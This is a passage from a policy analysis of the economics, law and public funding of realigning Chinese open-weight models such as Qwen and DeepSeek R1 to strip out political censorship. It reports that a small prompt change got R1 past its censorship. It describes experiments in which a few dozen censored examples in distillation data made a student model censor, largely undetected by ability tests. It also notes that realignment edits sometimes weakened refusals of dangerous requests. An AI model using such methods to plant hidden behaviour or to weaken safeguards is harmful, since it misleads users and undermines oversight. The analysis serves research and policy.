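To run a model on a laptop, the librarian needs a compressed copy. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces this to about 14 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Outsiders make nearly all of these copies. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face hosts 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and Qwen published only 54 of them. If nobody converts a realigned model, the librarian will probably end up with the original. Compression also rounds every parameter, which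 might weaken a small edit, so whoever compresses a realigned model should test it for slant again.

If someone uses a model through an app, it probably runs on an inference provider's chips. The provider has to keep a large model loaded even when no one is using it. A model the size of R1 needs four B200s, which cost about $175,000 a year. At $4 per million word fragments of output, the provider would have to sell about 240,000 answers a day, each 500 fragments long, to pay for the chips. A realigned model with less traffic than that loses money, and the provider can use the same chips for a more popular one.

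That may have happened to Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1. OpenRouter lists its release date as 21 April 2025, and no provider has served it there since 12 December 2025. The model's Hugging Face page already listed no provider in October 2025, and four people had used the page's button to request one. The weights are still available, but anyone who wants to use them has to find a server to run them on.

The app's default settings also matter, because most people never change them. Some companies now use software that sends simple tasks to cheap models, including Chinese ones, according to a study by the bank UBS cited by the Chinese journalist 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Software that chooses by price and ability won't favor a model for being realigned. Rai notes that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its own cloud service to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. Those customers presumably get Alibaba's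 version unless they ask for another.

The library's software may not even show the librarian which model it uses. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor drew criticism for building its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). A programmer using Composer 2 is using a model derived from Kimi, even if Kimi's name doesn't appear on the screen. Cursor's customers want working code, so the company has little commercial reason to check how the model describes Tiananmen.

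### Why some companies pay anyway

Companies that sell information have the most direct reason to pay for realignment. Perplexity's search engine would be a poor product if it answered questions about Taiwan with an official statement. Thomson Reuters sells news and legal research to customers who have to trust what they read. A few hundred thousand dollars is a minor development cost for companies of this size.

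Regulated customers are another reason. Albergotti interviewed Cyril Gorlla, founder of CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds models for banks and other regulated firms. Gorlla said these firms hesitate to use anything derived from a Chinese model, partly because they fear inherited censorship could distort its output. For example, a bank might ask about risk in the Chinese property sector and get an answer that plays it down. He described the firms as "stuck in paralysis" because staff ask for approval and never get it. A realigned model with a convincing audit could be worth a lot to such a bank, even though the original is free. Gorlla sells to these firms, so he has an interest in describing their problem this way.

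Companies also worry about their reputation, as the Cursor case shows. Realigning a Chinese model can satisfy critics who object to censorship, but not those who object to any Chinese model. American officials also worry about hidden security flaws, though Albergotti notes that there is no solid evidence of them. The models that CTGT sells to its own customers contain nothing from Chinese models.

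None of these motives gives a company much reason to promote the weights it publishes. Once Perplexity or Thomson Reuters has a model that works in its own product, other people's use of the free copy brings in no money. The company would earn nothing from hosting that copy for the public or realigning the next release for people who aren't customers.

### Why most users take the original

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek and other Chinese companies built models that compete on the global market after Baidu's Ernie Bot flopped. When Ernie Bot launched in 2023, observers expected censorship to hold back every Chinese language model. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the appeal of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to their being free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. Tight budgets add to that appeal.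 UBS found that about 60 per cent of companies had limited their AI spending in some way by June 2026.

Many of these users rarely see the censorship, because someone who wants a spreadsheet formula or a contract summary has no reason to ask about Tibet. How much they see also depends on the language they use. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors and translated them. R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi.

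Demand may be low partly because users don't know about the faults they would be paying to remove. Slanted place names and the code flaws that Hirundo reported are easy to miss.

Users who do notice have a free alternative to R1 1776, the realigned version. *R1dacted* found that a small change to the prompt made the original R1 write out its reasoning and answer in full for 97.9 per cent of the 10,030 prompts. The paper then compared these answers with R1 1776's answers to the same prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged R1's answers more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and another OpenAI model did so in 62.5 per cent. R1 1776 never refused, but it sometimes got facts wrong. For example, it wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The comparison relies on models as judges, but it suggests that a determined user gains little from the realigned version.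 The changed prompt doesn't help the librarian, who doesn't know about it and may not be able to change her app's instructions.

### Whether values pass to derived models

If most developers build on unmodified Chinese models, it matters whether the derived models keep the original models' values, which depends on how they are made. Compression and ordinary fine-tuning start from the original model's weights, so its values usually remain unless the new training happens to change them. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that tests consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official "information guidance" from them. Ozerov similarly found that fine-tuned Qwen models could return to their original lean.

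In distillation, by contrast, the student model starts from its own weights and learns from the teacher's outputs. Differences in training data explain the apparent contradictions in the evidence on distillation.

| Source | Student | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R1dacted* | Six Qwen and Llama models from DeepSeek | About 800,000 samples | Censored 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of 10,030 prompts |
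| *R1dacted* | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan | Censored 95.5 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan |
| Albergotti | GPT-OSS, an American model | Financial problems solved by DeepSeek V4 Flash | No measurable censorship passed on |

The first row covers the smaller models that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1. These models censored only a few answers, mostly about Tiananmen, and the researchers think some censored answers may have ended up in the training data. The researchers counted only refusals and stock replies to English prompts, so their count would miss the slant that Frank found in Qwen2.5-7B's answers in Chinese.

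The researchers then tested whether distillation could pass on censorship if the training data contained it. They took 1,000 examples normally used to teach reasoning, added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the mixture. With 10 added answers, the model censored its answers to 82 per cent of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, or 3 per cent of the data, the rate rose to 95.5 per cent. When they replaced R1's stock replies with one fixed refusal, 10 examples were enough to raise the rate to 98.5 per cent.

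Ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the change. With 30 censored answers added to its training data, the model scored 81 per cent in mathematics, compared with 85 per cent for a model trained without them, and slightly higher than that model on two other tests. The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects other than Taiwan, and the model began to skip its written reasoning on some science questions.

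CTGT tested a less direct route in July 2026, which its founder, cgorlla, describes in the forum post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to solve financial problems. None of the training data mentioned anything sensitive in China. CTGT then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models from different companies scored every answer from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.95 with a sample of human scores.

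On the main political pairs, the teacher, DeepSeek, scored 45 points differently on Chinese subjects than on matched subjects, about seven standard deviations from what chance would produce. Each student's gap was within 1 point of its starting model's gap. If the students' answers varied as much as the teacher's, one standard deviation would be about 6.5 points. The study therefore gives good evidence that the students did not copy the teacher's censorship, but it could have missed a shift of a few points.

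Several readers of the post objected that the result was obvious, because a model trained only on finance has no chance to learn about Tiananmen. Gorlla replied that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one, so the test matches what they do. The result also isn't quite that obvious, because earlier experiments on "subliminal learning" showed that a teacher model with a preference for owls could pass it on to a student through lists of numbers. But this worked only when teacher and student came from the same family, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS come from different families.

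Using a teacher and a student from different model families may not always prevent traits from transferring. In another forum post, *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers fine-tuned open models on answers that GPT-4o or Claude had given to 1,000 everyday questions. They removed every answer that named a model or a company, yet the students often began to identify themselves as GPT or Claude. The result may differ from CTGT's because everyday answers show much more of a teacher's style than solutions to financial problems do. The experiment tested identity, not political slant, but CTGT's result should still reassure a company that distils a general assistant from a Chinese model less than a bank that distils a model to solve financial problems.

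CTGT studied one teacher and one family of students, and Gorlla plans to try a Qwen student next, which he thinks is more likely to inherit censorship. Together, these results suggest that a student learns what its examples show. A company can screen out answers on sensitive subjects before training, which costs much less than realigning the student afterwards, but the *R1dacted* experiment shows that missing even 10 of them can be enough for the student to learn the censorship. Similarly, a student that learns only finance from a realigned teacher will probably keep its own politics instead of adopting the teacher's.

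### Cost, demand or delay

Cost helps explain why few realigned versions exist, but it is a weaker explanation for why people ignore the existing ones. Microsoft had already paid for MAI-DS-R1 and gave the weights away. The model runs on the same chips as R1, so a provider could have sold its answers at R1's price if enough people had wanted them. Hosting costs still matter, because a few hundred loyal users can't cover the cost of four B200s.

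Lack of demand fits the evidence better. People who don't mind the censorship, or never see it, use the original Chinese models. Many who do mind prefer to avoid Chinese models altogether, and they have alternatives. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with what is typical for its size and age. They find that two large American models, GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached about 17 to 20 times the typical level, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well below it. The remaining users for realigned versions are people who want a Chinese model's ability or price but not its politics, and who know that such versions exist.

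Delay probably hurt MAI-DS-R1 as well. It came out three months after R1, and DeepSeek released an improved R1 about five weeks later. Meinhardt and colleagues give both models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. The original R1 had 1,373 points and the update 1,426. If two models' ratings differ by *d*, people should prefer the higher-rated one in a share of comparisons equal to

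1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If one model is rated 53 points above another, people should prefer it in 58 per cent of comparisons. By early December 2025 the best open-weight model was rated 1,442, so people should have preferred it to the original R1 in 60 per cent of comparisons. MAI-DS-R1 lost its last provider on OpenRouter a week later. The table doesn't include its rating, but Microsoft reports that its general ability was about the same as R1's.

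These differences are modest, and delay can't explain everything, since old models often stay popular. According to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022 and none from 2026. Most of the 2022 models are probably small tools that companies built into their software years ago. So delay is likely to matter more for large chat models, whose users can switch by changing one line in their settings.

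Download records could help to separate the three explanations. Lambert and Brand have recorded total downloads for every public model on Hugging Face each day since July 2025. Researchers could use these records to calculate a realigned model's weekly downloads as a share of its starting model's. The share should start at a respectable level and drop when a successor appears if delay is the main problem, but should be low from the beginning if the problem is demand. The records start too late to show the first months of R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1, but they cover the Snowdon models and the two realigned versions of Qwen3.8-27B from October 2026. Arete-27B is a particularly good test because it is free, small enough to run on a single chip, and appeared while its starting model was still new, so neither cost nor delay would explain low use well.

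An inference provider could run a more direct experiment by offering the original and realigned versions at the same price and speed, making each the default for a random half of new customers, and counting how many switch. If hardly anyone switched, the default would matter more than the values, and a realigned version could reach many people if app makers chose it. If customers switched to the original, the provider could ask whether they had noticed a loss of ability or disliked the answers. Repeating the experiment with the realigned version at a discount would show how much price matters.

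Neither method would reveal much about the banks, which aren't in the data because they haven't adopted anything. A researcher would have to ask their compliance departments to assess three models of similar ability: an original Qwen, a realigned Qwen with an independent audit, and an American model. If a bank approved the audited Qwen but not the original, that would suggest it had lacked trustworthy evidence, which someone could pay to supply. If it approved only the American model, it would be objecting to where Qwen comes from, which realignment can't change.

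## What public provision could change

A library, a bank and a newspaper might all want the same realigned model with a convincing audit, but none gains enough to pay for the realignment and the audit alone. Governments fund weather forecasts and maps partly for this reason. Several governments already fund AI models, or the chips to train them, though little of that money seems to go to realignment.

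### Splitting a $1 million bill

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. The case for treating realignment as a public good is that copying the result is nearly free, most of the cost is fixed, and the people who benefit are scattered.

Copying a model is nearly free because its weights are files. The small Snowdon model's licence lets anyone use and change it, so a library in Nairobi can have a copy without taking anything from a bank in London. Training pairs and test questions can be shared in the same way. Running the model takes chips, though, and a chip answering one person's question has less time for everyone else's. Hosting is therefore an ordinary service that a company can charge for.

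At the prices assumed earlier for a ministry, realigning a 400-billion-parameter model in ten languages costs about $1 million before hosting, however many people use the result.

| Item | Cost | Share of the total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five engineers for six months | $300,000 | 28 |
| Preference pairs in ten languages | $600,000 | 57 |
| Compute | $54,000 | 5 |
| People who check the answers | $100,000 | 9 |

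These figures do not rise when another institution downloads the weights, though a careful one that works in another language would still spend perhaps $10,000 on its own check.

Suppose the benefits are scattered, with the model worth $50,000 to each of 50 institutions, or $2.5 million in total. The model costs $1 million, or $20,000 each if they all split it. But no institution will spend $1 million for a benefit of $50,000, and each does best if the others pay and publish the weights. They could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless enough others join. With 25 members, each would pay $40,000, which is still worthwhile. With fewer than 20, each share would exceed $50,000 and the plan would fail. Finding 20 willing institutions in different countries is slow, and a government or foundation can avoid the delay by paying the full cost.

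The weak point is the assumption that the model is worth $50,000 to each institution. If it is worth only $15,000, the total benefit is $750,000, which is less than the project costs, whoever pays for it. The low use of existing realigned models is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

To share a finished model, the 50 institutions also have to want the same one. A newspaper in Manila and one in Hanoi may both reject Beijing's account of the South China Sea and still disagree with each other. It makes sense to start by sharing work that is useful for models with different values, such as test questions and checked facts.

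Upkeep costs less. On the earlier assumptions about repeat work, each new starting model adds $324,000, or about $6,500 for each of the 50.

### Test sets and preference data

Shared test sets would remove part of the set-up cost. If an expert takes 30 minutes to write a question and list the facts a good answer needs, 500 questions cost $15,000 per language. Fifty institutions that each wrote their own set would spend $750,000. AI Singapore, a national research programme, maintains SEA-HELM, a public set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, alongside its SEA-LION language models. In 2023 Singapore's government announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for the wider language-model programme. A public test set on contested politics would also need a private portion.

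Preference data is the largest item in the $1 million, and people who work in smaller languages are the least likely to find existing data they can use. Aya, a project led by the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, shows that a shared collection can work. About 3,000 volunteers wrote or edited some 204,000 example answers in 65 languages, which Cohere published in 2024. At 15 minutes an answer and $60 an hour, the work would have cost about $3.1 million. But most of the examples answer everyday requests. Money matters more for specialist subjects, because a volunteer can explain a recipe in Kazakh but an account of arrests in Xinjiang needs someone who knows the documents.

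A public funder would do best to buy the good answers and their sources, because software can generate the rejected answers for each new release at little cost.

### Compute grants

Compute is only about 5 per cent of the $1 million, but it is the help governments offer most readily. The European Union and its member states planned to invest €10 billion between 2021 and 2027 in public supercomputers and the AI Factories attached to them. In 2025 small companies could apply through a fast route for up to 50,000 free GPU-hours. The largest such grant would cover the full search behind the large Snowdon model, an estimated 10,300 GPU-hours, nearly five times over.

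India instead subsidises the price of computing time. In 2024 its government approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. By 2025 the mission was offering about 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees per chip-hour. At that rate, the week on 64 chips that I priced at $54,000 for a university would cost about $8,000.

The American programme is smaller. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource since January 2024, with chips and cloud credits from agencies and companies. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, and in 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to operate it.

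Free chips help more than their share of a project's cost suggests, because connected servers are hard to rent for short periods at any price. But public chips are scarce too. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus, Switzerland's publicly funded language model, uses a significant share of the country's public computing. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the model's user community, acknowledged to her that people dispute how those resources are allocated. A realignment project would need a tiny fraction of the computing that Apertus uses.

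### Audits that anyone can read

An independent audit removes part of the checking cost, and it may be what a hesitant bank needs most. Private auditors have trouble selling audits to users, since the first buyer pays for evidence that everyone else can then read. Developers will pay for audits, but then the auditor works for the company whose model it judges.

The US government already audits Chinese models. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. CAISI found that these models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Having people read answers in ten languages from three realigned models would cost about $300,000, or 3 per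 cent of that amount.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's own versions of its models, not realigned ones, and counted Chinese narratives but not American ones. A ministry in Jakarta might reasonably want both counts. An auditor funded by several governments would find it easier to check for narratives from all of their countries.

### Hosting that outlasts a grant

Public hosting would cover the cost that a university is least likely to keep paying. If 50 institutions each ran a 400-billion-parameter model on their own four chips, they would spend a total of $8.75 million a year, and most of the chips would be idle most of the time. If four chips could handle their combined traffic, sharing them would cost $175,000 a year, or $3,500 per institution. Commercial inference providers pool customers in the same way, but they drop models that too few people use. A public host could promise to keep a version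 running for three years, for $525,000.

Public AI's Inference Utility already serves Apertus 1.5 to the public, and anyone can chat with the smaller version without logging in, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, the larger version takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on one B200, which costs about $43,800 a year, though heavy traffic would require more. When the utility opened in 2025, it ran on donated GPU time and advertising subsidies, and its organisers hoped that states and institutions would pay for it later. Such funding is unreliable for a newspaper that wants to use the same model next year.

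A free website also reaches only people who look for it. The Apertus team has therefore put version 1.5 into Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss technology company Proton. According to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), this gives the researchers direct feedback from real use for the first time. A realigned model needs a place in an existing assistant more than its own website.

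### Realigning a foreign model or building an open one

A government that dislikes Qwen's values could pay for its own model. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus from scratch. They publish its weights, training data, code and intermediate versions, along with a charter that sets out its values. The universities launched the programme behind it with more than 10 million GPU-hours and at least 20 million Swiss francs.

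Building from nothing costs far more than realigning. Apertus's developers trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion word fragments, which takes

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

At the chip speed and price used for R1, that is 5.8 million GPU-hours and $29 million, excluding staff and failed runs. The Swiss team continued the pre-training for version 1.5, released in July 2026. Public AI reports that this used 2 trillion more fragments for the large version and 4 trillion for the small one. That adds roughly $4.8 million. The money for the original run alone would cover realigning a foreign model in ten languages and then keeping up with more than 80 later releases.

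The Swiss money has paid for a model that is weaker than its competitors for many purposes. Ibrahim reports that the 70-billion-parameter version remains well behind open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works extensively with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions. Liip found version 1.5 more useful and more likely to indicate that it lacked information, but still too likely to add statements that its sources didn't support. Liip has not used it for clients.

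Other users are satisfied. Artificialy prefers Apertus for translating between Switzerland's national languages, and the canton of Ticino has chosen it for administrative documents. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Basel news site Bajour runs the model on its own hardware to prepare local political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts. Bajour is making its tools available to other newsrooms, the kind of sharing that proponents of the public-goods argument hope for. Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, and Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived models.

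The main advantage of a fully open model is that outsiders can trace where its values came from. Waight and colleagues could count scripted Chinese news in a training set only because the set was public, and nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for Qwen. But Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that a truly open developer is unlikely to use some data, which affects performance.

Excluding websites that opt out of AI training might also affect a model's politics. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the developers removed pages from such websites, including pages collected before the sites opted out. If independent newspapers opt out and state media don't, the remaining text will lean towards governments. Anyone can check whether this happened to Apertus, because the data is public, but adopters shouldn't assume that a model from a democratic country needs no audit. Swissinfo reports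 that Apertus, like other AI models, has biases.

In the United States, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) builds the fully open Olmo models. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for its open models, about half from each. That November, Ai2 released its flagship family, *Olmo 3*, and published every stage of its training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes the newest release, five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, meant to let researchers study how models learn using modest hardware. These models could help researchers find out how values form, but they cannot replace a 400-billion-parameter Qwen.

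AI Singapore does both. Its SEA-LION project began with its own models, then adapted Llama and Gemma, and in November 2025 released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It has since adapted Apertus too because, as Teo explained, researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on. The Qwen version was trained for Southeast Asian languages and contexts, so anyone worried about its answers on Taiwan would still have to test them.

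Realigning a strong foreign model is much better value than Apertus for a government that wants help with coding or research now. Apertus makes more sense for translation and confidential documents, and as a fallback in case foreign developers stop publishing their models.

### When European law treats a modifier as a provider

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. An adopter who realigns a model almost never takes on these duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set a rough test under which someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

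DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters in use for each. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the Commission's limit, a third of the original compute, would be 1.1 × 10²⁴. The R1 realignment run estimated earlier took 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 7,000 times less. If an adopter can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit falls to a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², which is still about 220 times more than the run used.

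Heavier training could exceed the lower limit. The large Thomson model's 88,000 GPU-hours come to about 9.5 × 10²² floating-point operations at the same assumed chip speed. Even then, a modifier's duties cover only the modification.

An adopter's obligations under the Act depend more on how it uses the model than on how it changed the model. The Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits. A ministry that uses a general-purpose system for such a purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system even if it never changed the model's values.

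### American evaluations and proposed bans

A realigned model can also lose potential users because of where it comes from. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI made by companies from China and three other countries. A public body that realigns Qwen would want to know whether such a rule covers derived models. If it did, American agencies couldn't use the realigned model however well it scored, and their contractors might avoid it too.

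Albergotti described an active debate inside the Trump administration in July 2026 over how to handle Chinese open models. Cyril Gorlla, whose company had been in touch with officials, said the officials' larger fear was that mass use could gradually turn American society towards Beijing's worldview. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, thought Gorlla's distillation results gave reason to question a ban, and compared the models to raw materials. Banning original Chinese models but exempting audited derived ones would raise demand for realignment more than any grant would, while banning both would end most of that demand in the United States.

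### Whether China will keep publishing weights

All of this depends on a supply of starting models, which the Chinese government could restrict. In July 2026 officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks covered unreleased models.

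The proposal that followed on 16 October is milder than those talks suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that open-source releases would receive automatic licences, in effect as soon as a company files for one. Technology that is already public would stay outside the controls, so models that people have already downloaded should be unaffected. Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the final rules take effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register before exporting them.

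*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises a post giving the thresholds, from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Under the catalogue, a model is large if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for ability. R1's base model used about a thirtieth of that compute, but the top-ten criterion could cover a much smaller model if it were good enough. China would also ban exports of large models trained on what it classes as "core data", and restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data". The post said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad.

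Under the draft, installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as a technology export, but selling answers from it through an API would not. A developer that wanted to avoid the export paperwork could stop publishing the weights of its best models and sell API access instead. Foreign users would still get the models' answers, but nobody outside the company could realign them.

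Developers are setting their own limits. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that compares each new model with existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the strongest open-weight one in these areas, but a model that matches or beats it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it has documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

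Political control is an unlikely reason for a Chinese crackdown. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that officials probably feel secure about dissidents because they monitor the Chinese internet closely and the released weights already have some political discipline built in. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. A joint American and British government analysis had found that recent top Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive abilities, which may help explain why the releases continued. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026), expects China may find open models too dangerous to release once they approach the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

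For now, Chinese developers are still releasing open-weight models. On 4 December 2026, TechNode also reported that Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, weeks after two companies realigned Qwen3.8. The most likely change is that Chinese developers will keep publishing small and mid-sized models but hold back a few of the strongest. Public bodies could still realign the published models, but the results would fall further behind the closed models that people can rent.

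### Propaganda and misuse

A government that pays for realignment can also choose the values. García-Ferrero and colleagues added political refusals to a model by reversing a steering vector, and a ministry could do the same and call the result balanced. The whole job costs about $1 million, so the ministry wouldn't need a shared international programme. The added risk of a public programme is that people may trust a slanted model because a respectable institution has endorsed it.

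Funders can reduce this danger by paying for tests, checked answers and audits, and leaving the final choice of values to the institutions that use them. Funders should publish everything except the private test questions, and every audit should include questions about the government that paid for it. These measures would work tolerably in a country with a free press, but they offer little protection where the government can silence the auditor.

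Albergotti worries that if censorship is easy to strip out, other guardrails are too. The experiments on small models support his concern, since edits aimed at political refusals sometimes also weakened refusals of dangerous requests. Refusing to fund realignment would do little about this, because the methods are already free, as are many models without safeguards. But public compute and hosting could give people a damaged model they couldn't otherwise run. A funder should therefore require tests with disguised and persistent requests before and after the work, and decline to host a version that has become less safe. A result like the large Snowdon model's 17-point fall in adversarial testing ought to delay a public launch.

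### Private supply and dependence on foreign developers

A government probably doesn't need to pay for a realigned model in English. Perplexity, Microsoft and Nous Research have already published the weights of theirs, and another free version would add little. Public money would add more where companies have less reason to spend, such as on versions in Kazakh or Khmer, on keeping an unprofitable version running, or on publishing an audit that might embarrass them. A cautious funder could start with tests and audits, which cost little, and pay for hosting only if people use the models that pass.

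Subsidy could also tie a country more closely to Alibaba or DeepSeek. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may come to view China more favourably, and that Qwen's users may send business to Chinese cloud companies. Removing the censorship at public expense would take away one of the main reasons to choose another model. The developer can't withdraw downloaded weights, but it can stop releasing new ones, leaving the adopter with an ageing model and engineers who know only that model family.

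How much this matters depends on what the money buys. An edit to Qwen's weights is useless for any other model, but the checked answers in ten languages, which make up most of the $600,000 for preference data, would work just as well for training Apertus or an American model. AI Singapore's work on several model families suggests that a public team can remain able to switch between models.
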